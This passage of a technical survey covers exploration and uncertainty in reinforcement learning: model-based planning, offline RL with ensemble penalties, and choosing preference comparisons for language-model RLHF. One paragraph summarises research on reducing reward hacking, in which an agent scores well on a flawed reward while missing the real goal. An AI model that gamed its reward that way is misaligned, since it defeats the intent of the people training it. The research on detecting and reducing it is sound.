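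The third problem is loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new targets. An exploring agent needs this ability because its targets change as regions it has explored stop being novel. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, an agent explored one arm and then stayed there, although the other arm was still new. A growing share of the neurons in its action network had almost stopped responding. DEVOTE periodically mixes the weights of $w$ and of the exploring policy with fresh random weights, usually in equal parts every 250,000 steps, but doesn't change the base network. With these soft resets, the agent moved on to the other arm. Inactive neurons are only part of the explanation, since weaker resets almost eliminated them and the agent still explored too little.

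### Benchmarks and ablations

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four other agents, using five random seeds per environment. All of them built on soft actor-critic, a standard method that keeps its policy somewhat random. The baselines were soft actor-critic on its own, RND, Thompson sampling with an ensemble and ordinary prior functions, and SOMBRL, which seeks states where a learned model of the environment is uncertain.

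The first three environments had no reward, and the score was the share of the state space that the agent visited.

| Environment | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, $N = 50$ | 500,000 | DEVOTE matches the best baseline |
| Spiral maze | 5 million | DEVOTE best; Thompson sampling good; RND fails |
| Running robot (Cheetah) | 5 million | DEVOTE best; RND and SOMBRL beat plain soft actor-critic |

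Two further tasks, with 40 million steps each, had rewards that led the agent into a dead end. In the first, a four-legged robot earned reward for moving towards a goal behind a wall, but had to detour to reach it. In the second, a robot arm earned reward for lifting a cube, but received no guidance towards the cube's target location. DEVOTE had the highest return on both tasks. RND was the only other agent to reach the goal behind the wall, but it explored less than plain soft actor-critic in the cube task.

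Diaz-Bone and colleagues found little benefit from Thompson sampling on DeepSea, although ensembles with prior functions solved large DeepSea grids on bsuite. Among other differences between the tests, bsuite includes the reward and scores success, while Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed the reward and counted visited cells. The contrast supports their complaint that such methods are sensitive to details.

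Removing one component at a time showed that the separated loss improved coverage in all three reward-free environments. Soft resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps moving. The Fourier priors mattered most for the running robot and hardly at all on DeepSea, where the network receives each cell as a separate input, so almost any random function can distinguish visited cells from new ones.

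DEVOTE has no regret guarantee. All five environments also provide a compact description of the state. With images as input, distance between inputs may be a poor measure of how similar two states are, and the Fourier priors would be harder to use.

### How accurate the posterior has to be

The final version of DEVOTE changes the loss above only by passing back the magnitude $|g' + c'|$ instead of the signed value $g' + c'$, because this led to better exploration. The exploring policy then maximises the base value plus the novelty averaged over all indices, so the agent no longer follows one sampled value function.

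After this change, the values no longer represent a posterior. With signed values, each index defines a possible value function, and positive and negative errors along a path partly cancel. In the earlier chain of 100 states, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 add up to a total with a standard deviation of 1, while their magnitudes add up to about 8. DEVOTE thus brings back the overstatement that the uncertainty Bellman equation was meant to remove. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also chose the length scale for each environment, from 1 to 7.5, by how well the agent explored, not by how well the prior described the true values.

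Vashishtha's agent, tested on DeepSea in 2026, is also designed to be optimistic. Its invented data have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, although only one cell in the grid gives a reward. The weight of these data falls as the agent encounters surprising results, whereas in an exact posterior it would fall with every observation. On a 20-row grid, the agent needed 602 episodes on average to settle on the best policy, compared with 5,210 for Bootstrapped DQN with 20 heads and prior functions. Without the invented data, Vashishtha's agent failed in all ten runs. The full agent could also solve a 50-row grid in about 1,900 episodes.

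Other optimistic methods also succeed on DeepSea. The agent in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* reached the goal of a 250-row DeepSea within a million episodes in 99 of 100 runs. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* fits several noisy value functions and takes the highest prediction, which is more likely to be optimistic than the prediction of any single fit. On a 10-row DeepSea, this did about as well as explicit upper confidence bounds.

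An accurate posterior doesn't guarantee good exploration either. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) compares methods on MDPs small enough for exact Bayesian updates. PSRL scaled poorly on DeepSea as the grid grew, even though it sampled from an exact posterior. Ma and Lee suspect that it samples too often and so keeps exploring when it has nearly converged. Their agent plans with the average MDP but, where it is uncertain, replaces part of the estimated reward with a measure of its uncertainty. On a noisy five-state chain, it earned an average of 3,473 over 1,000 steps, while PSRL earned 3,158.

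These results weaken the claim that good exploration depends on a faithful posterior, but they don't contradict the theory behind Bootstrapped DQN. Osband and colleagues expected it to work as long as its value estimates were optimistic enough, or at least as spread out as the correct posterior. Too little uncertainty is still dangerous. Ma and Lee prove that their agent can choose the worse of two actions forever if its prior is confidently wrong.

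The benchmarks also favour excessive exploration. An unnecessary trip to the corner of DeepSea reduces the reward by 0.01, compared with a possible gain of 1 in every later episode, and in an environment without rewards, unnecessary exploration loses nothing. Only one of these comparisons, the two-action test of the uncertainty Bellman equation, was designed to penalise overstated uncertainty. In that test, the agent gave up reward whenever it explored the wrong path, and the more accurate estimate performed better.

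## Planning with a learned model and learning from fixed data

Bootstrapped DQN and most of the other agents tested on DeepSea learn values directly. An agent can instead learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It plans by simulating many action sequences in the model, adding up the predicted rewards for each and picking the sequence with the highest total. Simulated steps use no real data, so a robot can learn a task in far fewer trials. But a plan is reliable only if the model's predictions are accurate for the states the plan leads to.

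### How a planner finds a model's errors

A planner that searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward tends to find one whose reward the model overestimates. This is the optimizer's curse applied to action sequences instead of single actions. A more thorough planner makes it worse because it compares more sequences.

Long simulations also often leave the range of the training data, as *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) points out. If the model gives only one prediction, that prediction is then essentially arbitrary but treated as certain. Suppose a robot's training data contain no collisions, and its model predicts that it can drive through a wall. The shortest predicted route to the goal may then go through the wall, even if the model is accurate on every recorded transition.

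An agent that keeps learning will hit the wall, add the collision to its data and correct the model. As in a bandit, this process does not correct the model when it underrates an option.

### PILCO and PETS

Deisenroth and colleagues describe PILCO, which uses a Gaussian process as its dynamics model. After the robot first moves at random, PILCO repeatedly fits the model to all transitions so far, predicts the distribution of states over a whole trial, adjusts the policy to lower the expected cost, and runs the new policy on the robot. To predict a trial, it approximates the state distribution after each time step by a Gaussian and uses that as the input for the next. The model predicts a wide range of outcomes in unfamiliar states, so a policy's expected cost includes bad outcomes as well as good ones.

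Gaussian processes need a lot of computation on large datasets, and the usual versions assume smooth dynamics, which suits a walking robot poorly because its motion changes abruptly when its feet strike the ground. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five networks. Each network trains on its own random resample of the data and outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents noise in the environment, and disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty.

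Their method, PETS, learns no policy. At every time step, it does the following:

1. Propose a set of action sequences, then repeatedly propose new ones similar to those that scored best.
2. Simulate each sequence 20 times from the current state.
3. Average the predicted reward over the 20 simulations.
4. Take the first action of the best sequence, then plan again from the state that follows.

On a simulated running robot, PETS needed 1/8 as much data as soft actor-critic and 1/125 as much as another standard model-free method. Ensembles of networks that also predicted noise did best on three of the four tasks, and a single network with no uncertainty estimate did worst.

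A single network's predicted variance is unreliable in unfamiliar states because training does not constrain it away from the data. Chua and colleagues saw it sometimes collapse to zero or grow without limit, so they restricted it to the range of values found on the training data.

### Keeping or redrawing the ensemble member

In the second step of PETS, each simulation can use either one ensemble member for the whole trajectory or a member redrawn at random at every time step. Chua and colleagues tried both.

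Suppose half the members predict that a robot drifts one unit to the right at each step, and the other half predict one unit to the left. From any given state, both methods predict a move of $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Over 25 steps, however, they give very different predictions:

| | Member kept | Member redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction | $\pm 1$, equally likely | $\pm 1$, equally likely |
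| Standard deviation after 25 steps | 25 | 5 |
| Probability of reaching a wall 15 units away on either side | 1 | 0.005 |

If the same ensemble member is kept for every step, the robot ends 25 units to the left or right. If a member is redrawn at each step, the moves mostly cancel, and the robot's final position has a variance of 25. These cases correspond to the fixed coin and the fair coin, with time steps in place of tosses. The one-step predictions are marginal predictions, and the distribution over whole trajectories is a joint prediction.

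If the robot has one unknown but constant drift, keeping the same ensemble member throughout a trajectory is correct. This also lets the planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because differences between members' average trajectories are epistemic and variation within each member's trajectories is aleatoric. Redrawing members mixes the two. PILCO has the same limitation because it treats model uncertainty as fresh noise at each step. Deisenroth and colleagues mention an earlier method that sampled the model's parameters instead, which accounts for the dependence over time.

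The effect of this choice depends on the reward. If the reward is proportional to the robot's position, both methods give the same expected total, because the average position is the same. If the cost is the squared distance from the start, the expected cost at step 25 is 625 if the member is kept and 25 if it is redrawn.

In the PETS experiments, the type of model mattered more than the method of simulation, which made only a minor difference. One likely reason is that PETS replans after every step from the state it has actually reached, which corrects errors before they accumulate. An agent that has to commit to a long plan could not correct its errors this way.

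The spread of the simulations also affects how far ahead PETS can usefully plan. As the simulations diverge, the predicted reward in the distant future depends less and less on the first action, so rewards too far ahead to predict have little effect on which action the planner chooses. A model without uncertainty lacks this safeguard, and its performance dropped when Chua and colleagues set the planning horizon too long.

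### Recalibrating a dynamics model

If a model's one-step probabilities are wrong, the agent can recalibrate them. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add this step to the usual loop of acting, training and planning. They set aside some of the recorded transitions and find where each real next state falls in the predicted distribution. If only 70% of the real values fall below the model's 80th percentile, the recalibrated model treats that value as its 70th percentile. They fit a simple curve to these results to make the same kind of correction at every percentile.

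They first applied it to contextual bandits, with an agent that assumes linear rewards and picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound. On artificial data that really were linear, recalibration made no significant difference. On real datasets, the total rewards over ten trials averaged:

| Dataset | Original agent | Recalibrated agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | 3,122 |
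| Forest cover | 558 | 678 | 1,200 |
| Adult | 131 | 199 | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | 1,200 |

Even the recalibrated agent earned far less than the maximum, because a linear model cannot represent these rewards well.

A second task was to order perishable goods for a supermarket chain, using sales records for 100 products. A dropout network forecast demand for the next five days, and a planner chose the orders. The measure of performance was the number of wasted units plus the number of units that customers wanted but could not buy. Recalibration raised waste from 3,148 to 7,466 units but cut unmet demand from 17,358 to 9,327. This total therefore fell by 18%, although the paper's text gives 14%. With the original model, the planner had ordered too little, a kind of error that better one-step probabilities can fix.

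Malik and colleagues also recalibrated a version of PETS on three simulated control tasks. The recalibrated version learned at least as fast as the original on all three, and on the running robot task it needed about half as much data as the previous best method.

However, one-step recalibration cannot correct dependence over time. If half of all robots in the drift example drift each way, the one-step predictions are already perfectly calibrated. Recalibration therefore leaves them unchanged, whether the simulation keeps or redraws its members. The version of PETS that Malik and colleagues recalibrated draws each next state from a Gaussian with the ensemble's overall mean and variance. In the example, that version would give a spread of 5, and recalibration would not raise it to 25.

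Under their theorem, a model gives the correct value for a policy if it is calibrated on the states and actions that the policy produces. The value here is an average over the states the policy visits in the long run. A planner needs more than calibration, because a calibrated model may still give the same forecast for a good action and a bad one, like the forecaster who gives every patient the base rate.

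Many recent world models (learned models of an environment) have no probabilities to recalibrate. Joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), for example, predict a compressed representation of a future image instead of its pixels. Researchers already use them to plan robot movements, but *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) notes that existing versions give only a single prediction. Huang's model predicts a distribution, from which a planner can draw samples. The only experiment used a small linear system with distracting noise, so it does not show whether the uncertainty improves planning on a robot. As with a single PETS network, a distribution from one trained model can also fail to show where the model lacks data.

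### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records. It cannot try actions during training, so its overestimates go uncorrected. Most offline methods therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty, whereas an exploring agent adds a bonus for it.

One common method trains an ensemble of value functions $Q_1, \dots, Q_K$ and acts on a lower bound:

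$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_k\, Q_k(s,a) - \beta\, \text{sd}_k\, Q_k(s,a).$$

Suppose action A has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and action B has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. With $\beta = 1$, the lower bounds are 4.5 and 3, so the agent takes A. An agent that explores using upper bounds would compare 5.5 with 9 and take B.

Methods that learn a dynamics model can subtract a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement from each simulated reward. Either penalty approximates choosing the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case,

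$$\max_\pi \min_{M} J(\pi, M),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $M$ ranges over the environments that fit the data.

A similar penalty can guard against errors in the reward itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when value estimates disagree or when people rate the same behaviour differently. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on a flawed reward but misses the real goal. In grid worlds with simulated raters, the method reduced cases of reward hacking by up to 93.6%. It assumes that the reward is less reliable where uncertainty is higher, so it would not catch an error that all the raters and value functions shared.

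### Why ensemble members need separate targets

The lower bound depends on how the ensemble trains. With independent targets, as in Bootstrapped DQN, each member computes its training target from its own value for the next state. With shared targets, all members use the same value. This is often the ensemble's lower bound, in which case the penalty applies during training as well as at the end. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that shared targets were more common and proved that sharing targets can turn the penalty into a bonus.

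The theorem covers very wide networks that differ only in their random starting weights. With independent targets, the method propagates errors back through the states before computing a standard deviation. If the networks share targets, it computes a standard deviation at each state and propagates those back instead. When the errors along a path are independent, sharing targets therefore overstates the total uncertainty, as adding a bonus for every step did in exploration.

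The opposite can happen because a network's value at one state affects its value at others. Suppose that lowering the target linked to state B by 1 raises the predicted value of state A by 0.5, and that the local standard deviation is 1 at A and 4 at B. With shared targets, the penalty of 4 at B raises the value of A by 2, while A's own penalty lowers it by only 1, so the supposed lower bound for A is 1 above the ordinary estimate. With independent targets and independent errors, the standard deviation at A is $\sqrt{1^2 + (0.5 \times 4)^2} = 2.24$, and subtracting it always lowers the estimate.

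In 1,000 random simulations with linear models, after excluding runs in which training would diverge, Ghasemipour and colleagues found 221 in which sharing targets had turned at least one penalty into a bonus. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the data, however, shared targets gave lower bounds much like those from independent targets.

They then built MSG, an offline method with independent targets, and tested it on mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot has to combine parts of recorded routes. The table compares MSG with CQL and IQL, two leading methods of the time that do not rely on large ensembles.

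| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 members | MSG, 64 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets failed completely on these mazes, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. On simpler tasks, where the recorded behaviour is close to what the agent should do, an ensemble of four members with shared targets could match MSG, and larger ensembles brought no noticeable gain.

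Training an ensemble of 64 separate networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training a single network. Three kinds of ensemble that need less compute, including one with several heads on a shared body, were unreliable in the mazes and failed with most settings. Bootstrapped DQN had used such heads successfully on Atari, where new data could correct its mistakes.

MSG's bounds are not calibrated in any ordinary sense. In the mazes, the best results came from subtracting four or eight standard deviations. A Gaussian variable falls four or more standard deviations below its mean only about once in 30,000 cases, so such a large multiplier suggests that the ensemble's standard deviation is too small for its errors. Most of the runs in the table also used a second penalty, which lowers the value of the policy's actions relative to those in the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this penalty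 necessary when the data covered only a narrow range of behaviour, because an ensemble cannot predict the result of a bad action if its training data contain none.

### Adapting when uncertainty remains

A deployed agent still sees the results of its actions, but penalties are based on the assumption that it must settle on one way of acting before deployment. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driver whose data cover main roads well and side streets poorly. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes. A side street has a 0.7 probability of being clear, and it takes 20 minutes if clear and 60 if busy. The driver can also turn back after seeing traffic, which makes the whole trip 40 minutes.

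| Plan | Clear | Busy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Side street throughout | 20 | 60 | 32 |
| Side street, turning back if busy | 20 | 40 | 26 |

A cautious method picks the main road because it has the best worst case. The adaptive plan is faster on average, but it only works because the driver can turn back. If the driver couldn't, as on a one-way street, the main road would be the right choice.

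Ghosh and colleagues describe the problem as a Bayes-adaptive MDP that starts from the posterior given the fixed dataset. The agent maximises its expected reward over the environments that the data leave possible:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J(\pi, M)\big].$$

The best policy generally depends on what has happened since deployment, even though a policy that uses only the current state could be optimal if the environment were known.

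They prove that the difference can be large. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with an exit at one end, $n$ steps away, but does not know which end. An adaptive agent walks to one end and, if there is no exit, to the other. This takes $n$ or $3n$ steps, for an average of $2n$. An agent whose policy depends only on its position cannot use the fact that it has already tried one end. If it always goes right, it never finds an exit on the left, and if it moves partly at random, it needs at least $n^2/2$ steps on average. For $n = 20$, the adaptive agent needs 40 steps on average and the position-only agent at least 200, and making the position-only agent more cautious would not help.

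Their algorithm, APE-V, trains an ensemble of value functions together with a policy whose input includes a weight for each member. All weights start equal. After each real transition, APE-V multiplies member $k$'s weight by

$$\exp\!\Big(\!-\big(Q_k(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_k(s',a')\big)^2\Big)$$

and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two members' predictions are off by 0.5 and 2, their weights become 0.98 and 0.02. During training the policy practises with many different weights, so that it can respond to whatever it observes later.

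In one test, an agent had to leave a room through the only unlocked door of four. It could identify that door from an image. A policy that ignores history keeps trying the same wrong door. The lower-bound agent sometimes failed to try any door. For instance, if one value function gives 1 for going right and $-1$ for going up, and another gives the reverse, both actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their lower bounds are $-1$, so the agent stands still, which is certain to give 0. APE-V often succeeded even when only one of its five value functions had identified the right door from the image.

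After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones, compared with 23% for a lower-bound version. With 1,000 training mazes, they solved 79% and 75%, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. The gains on standard robot datasets were also small. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that those datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses plausible, so the agent has little to adapt to.

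### Long simulations without a penalty

Later work applied the same idea to learned dynamics models. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example of two slot machines. The dataset covers only the first, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first machine, while an agent without one learns to test the second briefly and then stay with the better machine.

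Suppose the second agent tries the unknown machine ten times and keeps playing it only if it wins at least six times. Over 100 rounds, the agent gains about 29 wins if the machine pays 80% of the time and loses about 3 if it pays 20%. The loss is small because the agent can stop after ten rounds.

NEUBAY, the algorithm Ni and colleagues developed from this idea, trains a policy with memory inside an ensemble of learned models, using one member throughout each simulation. Keeping the same member matters more here than in PETS because the policy has to learn to identify its environment from its first few steps. In the drift example, the policy can then predict every later move from the first. If the simulation redrew the member at each step, past moves would not help predict future drift, and the policy would learn to ignore its memory.

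NEUBAY uses long simulations instead of a penalty to limit overestimated values. When a simulation stops after $H$ steps, the value function estimates the remaining reward, with weight $\gamma^H$. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the value function overestimates by 10, this adds 9.5 to the target after 5 steps, 5.3 after 64 and 0.06 after 512. However, longer simulations rely more on predicted rewards, and errors in the model can accumulate. NEUBAY therefore ends a simulation when the ensemble's predictions for a state and action disagree too much, compared with their disagreement on the recorded data.

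The simulations typically ran for 64 to 512 steps, and versions limited to short simulations failed because they overestimated values. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new best results on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best when the recorded behaviour was poor, or was of medium quality with moderate coverage of the possible actions. In these cases, an agent has most to gain by departing from its data. The results show that an offline agent can often do without uncertainty penalties.

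Caution can also make later learning harder. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training should preserve promising but uncertain actions if the agent will continue to learn after deployment. A policy that gives a good action a probability of one in a million will almost never try it, so further training is unlikely to reveal its value. They add that an adaptive policy can still avoid serious risks, for example by requiring stronger evidence before taking an irreversible action.

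## Exploration in the training and use of language models

An offline agent must learn from existing data, but the developers of a language model can often choose which data to collect, because they decide which of its responses people compare. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then usually train it on people's preferences, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates two responses to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score responses, and developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

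If the reward model gives responses $y$ and $y'$ the scores $r$ and $r'$, the usual Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that the rater picks $y$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + e^{r'}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Each comparison takes a rater's time and shows only which of the two responses the rater chose. It also changes the reward model, which in turn changes the responses the language model writes next. Choosing which pairs to compare is therefore a contextual bandit problem in which the agent sees comparisons instead of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as a sequential design problem and adds the choice of rater, since the information in a comparison also depends on who answers.

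### Which comparison to ask about

Suppose a language model generates the responses "Positive", "Positive sentiment" and "Neutral" to a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative. In an ensemble of reward models, half the networks score the first two responses 1 and the third −1, and the other half give the opposite scores.

| Comparison | Half the networks | Other half | Average | Variance |
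|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" preferred to "Positive sentiment" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Positive" preferred to "Neutral" | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.145 |

Each response's score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast for both comparisons is 0.5. But the first comparison teaches the agent nothing about the scores, because every network gives the two paraphrases equal scores. The second comparison shows which half of the ensemble is more likely to be right. An agent that treated the three scores as independent would give both comparisons a variance of 0.073 and could not tell which one was more useful to ask about.

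The variance in the last column is the epistemic part of the variance of the rater's choice, which is a yes-or-no outcome. This epistemic part depends on the joint prediction for the two scores.

### First experiments with a fixed language model

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) tested several rules for choosing which pairs of responses to compare. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, generated 100 responses, and the rule picked two. After every 32 comparisons, the agent updated its reward model, a small network on top of Gemini Nano's last hidden layer. For rules that need uncertainty estimates, the agent used an ensemble of ten such networks, with a penalty that pulled each one towards its own random starting weights.

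| Rule | How it picks two responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | At random | Slowest |
| Boltzmann | At random, favouring high scores from one network | Best of the rules without uncertainty estimates |
| Infomax | The pair with the largest variance in predicted choice | Very good early, later far behind the best |
| Double Thompson sampling | The favourite responses of two randomly drawn networks | Best |

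Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. The language model itself stayed fixed. To measure performance, the agent picked the highest-scoring of 100 responses to a new prompt and compared it with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano.

Infomax may have performed worse than double Thompson sampling because it chooses informative comparisons even when they don't help to find the best response. Suppose response A has a known score of 3, B is equally likely to score 2.5 or 3.5, C has a known score of 0, and D is equally likely to score −2 or 2. Only A or B can be the best, and double Thompson sampling compares these two. Infomax compares C with D, because the predicted choice varies most for that pair.

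A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the raters in this experiment. Their choices were noisy, and two choices between the same pair of responses agreed only 62% of the time on average. For one prompt, the simulated raters preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. The agent using double Thompson sampling sometimes favoured the wrong response, but its uncertainty interval still included the right answer, and it eventually came to favour the right response. The Boltzmann agent still favoured the wrong response after 40,000 comparisons.

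### Updating the language model as labels arrive

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also trained the language model during the experiment. They used a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. Their algorithm repeats four steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

1. The language model writes sixteen responses to each prompt.
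2. For each of the 120 possible pairs, 100 reward heads predict the rater's choice.
3. The rater compares the pair whose predicted choice varies most across the heads.
4. The reward model learns from the 64 choices, and the language model then learns from the updated scores.

Each of the 100 heads adds a small trainable network and its own prior function to the main score. Together they add well under 5% to the parameter count. The heads share one large network, which is trained only through the main score. As with a Bayesian last layer, they cannot represent uncertainty about differences between responses that the shared network's features do not capture. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

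In the fourth step, the training signal for each response in a pair is the predicted probability that it wins, minus 1/2. With this signal, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the algorithm performed as well as offline training with 200,000. Performance was measured by how often, on 1,000 new prompts, the simulated rater preferred the trained model's responses to those of the same Gemma model before preference training.

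### How much of the gain comes from exploration

The tenfold gain combines the effects of online updating and exploration. Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

| Method | When the language model changes | Which pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all labels are in | Two random responses from the starting model |
| Periodic | Retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses from the latest model |
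| Online | After every 64 labels | A random two of sixteen |
| Information-directed | After every 64 labels | The pair with the largest variance |

The last two methods differ mainly in how they choose the pair, so comparing them isolates the effect of exploration. The information-directed version also has a larger main reward head, but a larger head did not help the other methods. Online updating alone did much better than offline training, and adding exploration produced another large gain. Asghari and colleagues plot these differences but quantify only the combined gain.

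Their rule for choosing pairs is essentially infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. It probably succeeds here partly because the language model improves during training. Poor responses become rarer among the sixteen candidates, so the rule wastes fewer comparisons on them.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion offline labels, a gain of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

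$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

to each method's win rate after $n$ labels, with separate values of $a$ and $b$. If the gain is 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, the exponent $b$ for exploration must be about 2.2 times the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. The projection also assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape up to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the comparison.

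The raters were again simulated, this time by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. This model is much larger than the Gemma model, so its preferences are hard to imitate. But its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the agent's reward model assumes, whereas real raters may be less consistent. The same simulator judged the final responses, so the experiment does not show how much people would prefer them.

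### When random pairs are good enough

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection when training models of up to seven billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Active selection did not reliably raise win rates more than random pairs did, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

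However, their selection rule did not measure epistemic uncertainty. It first picked prompts to which the language model gave varied responses, then pairs with a large gap in implied reward. A request for a poem has many possible answers even if the model predicts raters' preferences perfectly. If the implied gap is 4, the model gives one response a 98% chance of winning, so the label will rarely contradict this prediction.

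Oh and colleagues suggest that pairs of fresh responses from the current model are already informative. This agrees with the strong results of online training with random pairs in the Gemma experiment. They did find one advantage of active selection: stability. With one of the judges, a two-billion-parameter model trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks because some runs collapsed, but it lost nothing with active selection.

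Pairs with a large gap in predicted quality can still be useful. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined uncertainty estimates with a preference for such pairs, and the resulting datasets matched or beat fixed ones with as little as a sixth of the labels. A reward model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner, but the pair can give a language model a clear example to learn from. The best pair therefore depends on whether the data will train the reward model or the language model.

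*RewardUQ* (2026) compared reward models that estimate uncertainty and concluded that most earlier work would have done better to start from a model already tuned to predict rewards. Instead of using an ensemble, Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, update a distribution over the reward model's parameters after each comparison. On simulated control tasks, this needed less data and ran faster than other Bayesian methods, but they did not test it on language models.

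### Optimism without an uncertainty model

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, add exploration to DPO with a one-line change and no ensemble. DPO treats the language model itself as a reward model. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model now gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under the starting model, the implied reward is

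$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

up to a constant for each prompt. Training minimises the log loss of the raters' choices under these implied rewards. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point.

XPO adds the term $\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i)$ to the loss, where the $\tilde{y}_i$ are responses from the starting model. Minimising this term shifts probability from those responses to ones that the starting model rarely writes. The comparisons counteract this shift where raters have rejected the rarer responses. XPO is therefore an optimistic method, like upper confidence bounds.

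Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO without such a term can fail even with only two possible responses, because raters may never see the better response if the starting model almost never writes it. For some starting models, the trained model has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds for $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion for $\beta = 0.005$.

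For XPO, the shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{C \log|\Pi| / T}$, ignoring factors that are logarithmic in $T$ or depend on the range of rewards. $|\Pi|$ is the number of language models under consideration, and $C$ measures how hard it is to cover all their responses with one sampling distribution. With two responses, choosing each half the time gives $C \le 2$, however biased the starting model is. But one of the omitted factors is $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, and this is about 22,000 for $R = 5$. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, and finding it probably becomes harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

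In a small experiment, Xie and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds with and without the extra term. The scores on two chat benchmarks were:

| Round | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

XPO starts slightly behind and ends about two points ahead, as one might expect of a method that explores. But Xie and colleagues warn that scores can differ by three or four points between random seeds, so the result is only suggestive. Asghari and colleagues tried methods that don't use a reward model, but could not make any of them competitive with their online algorithm. An explicit uncertainty model therefore has stronger experimental support so far, although nobody has compared XPO directly with the 100-head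 ensemble.

### Language models that explore from context

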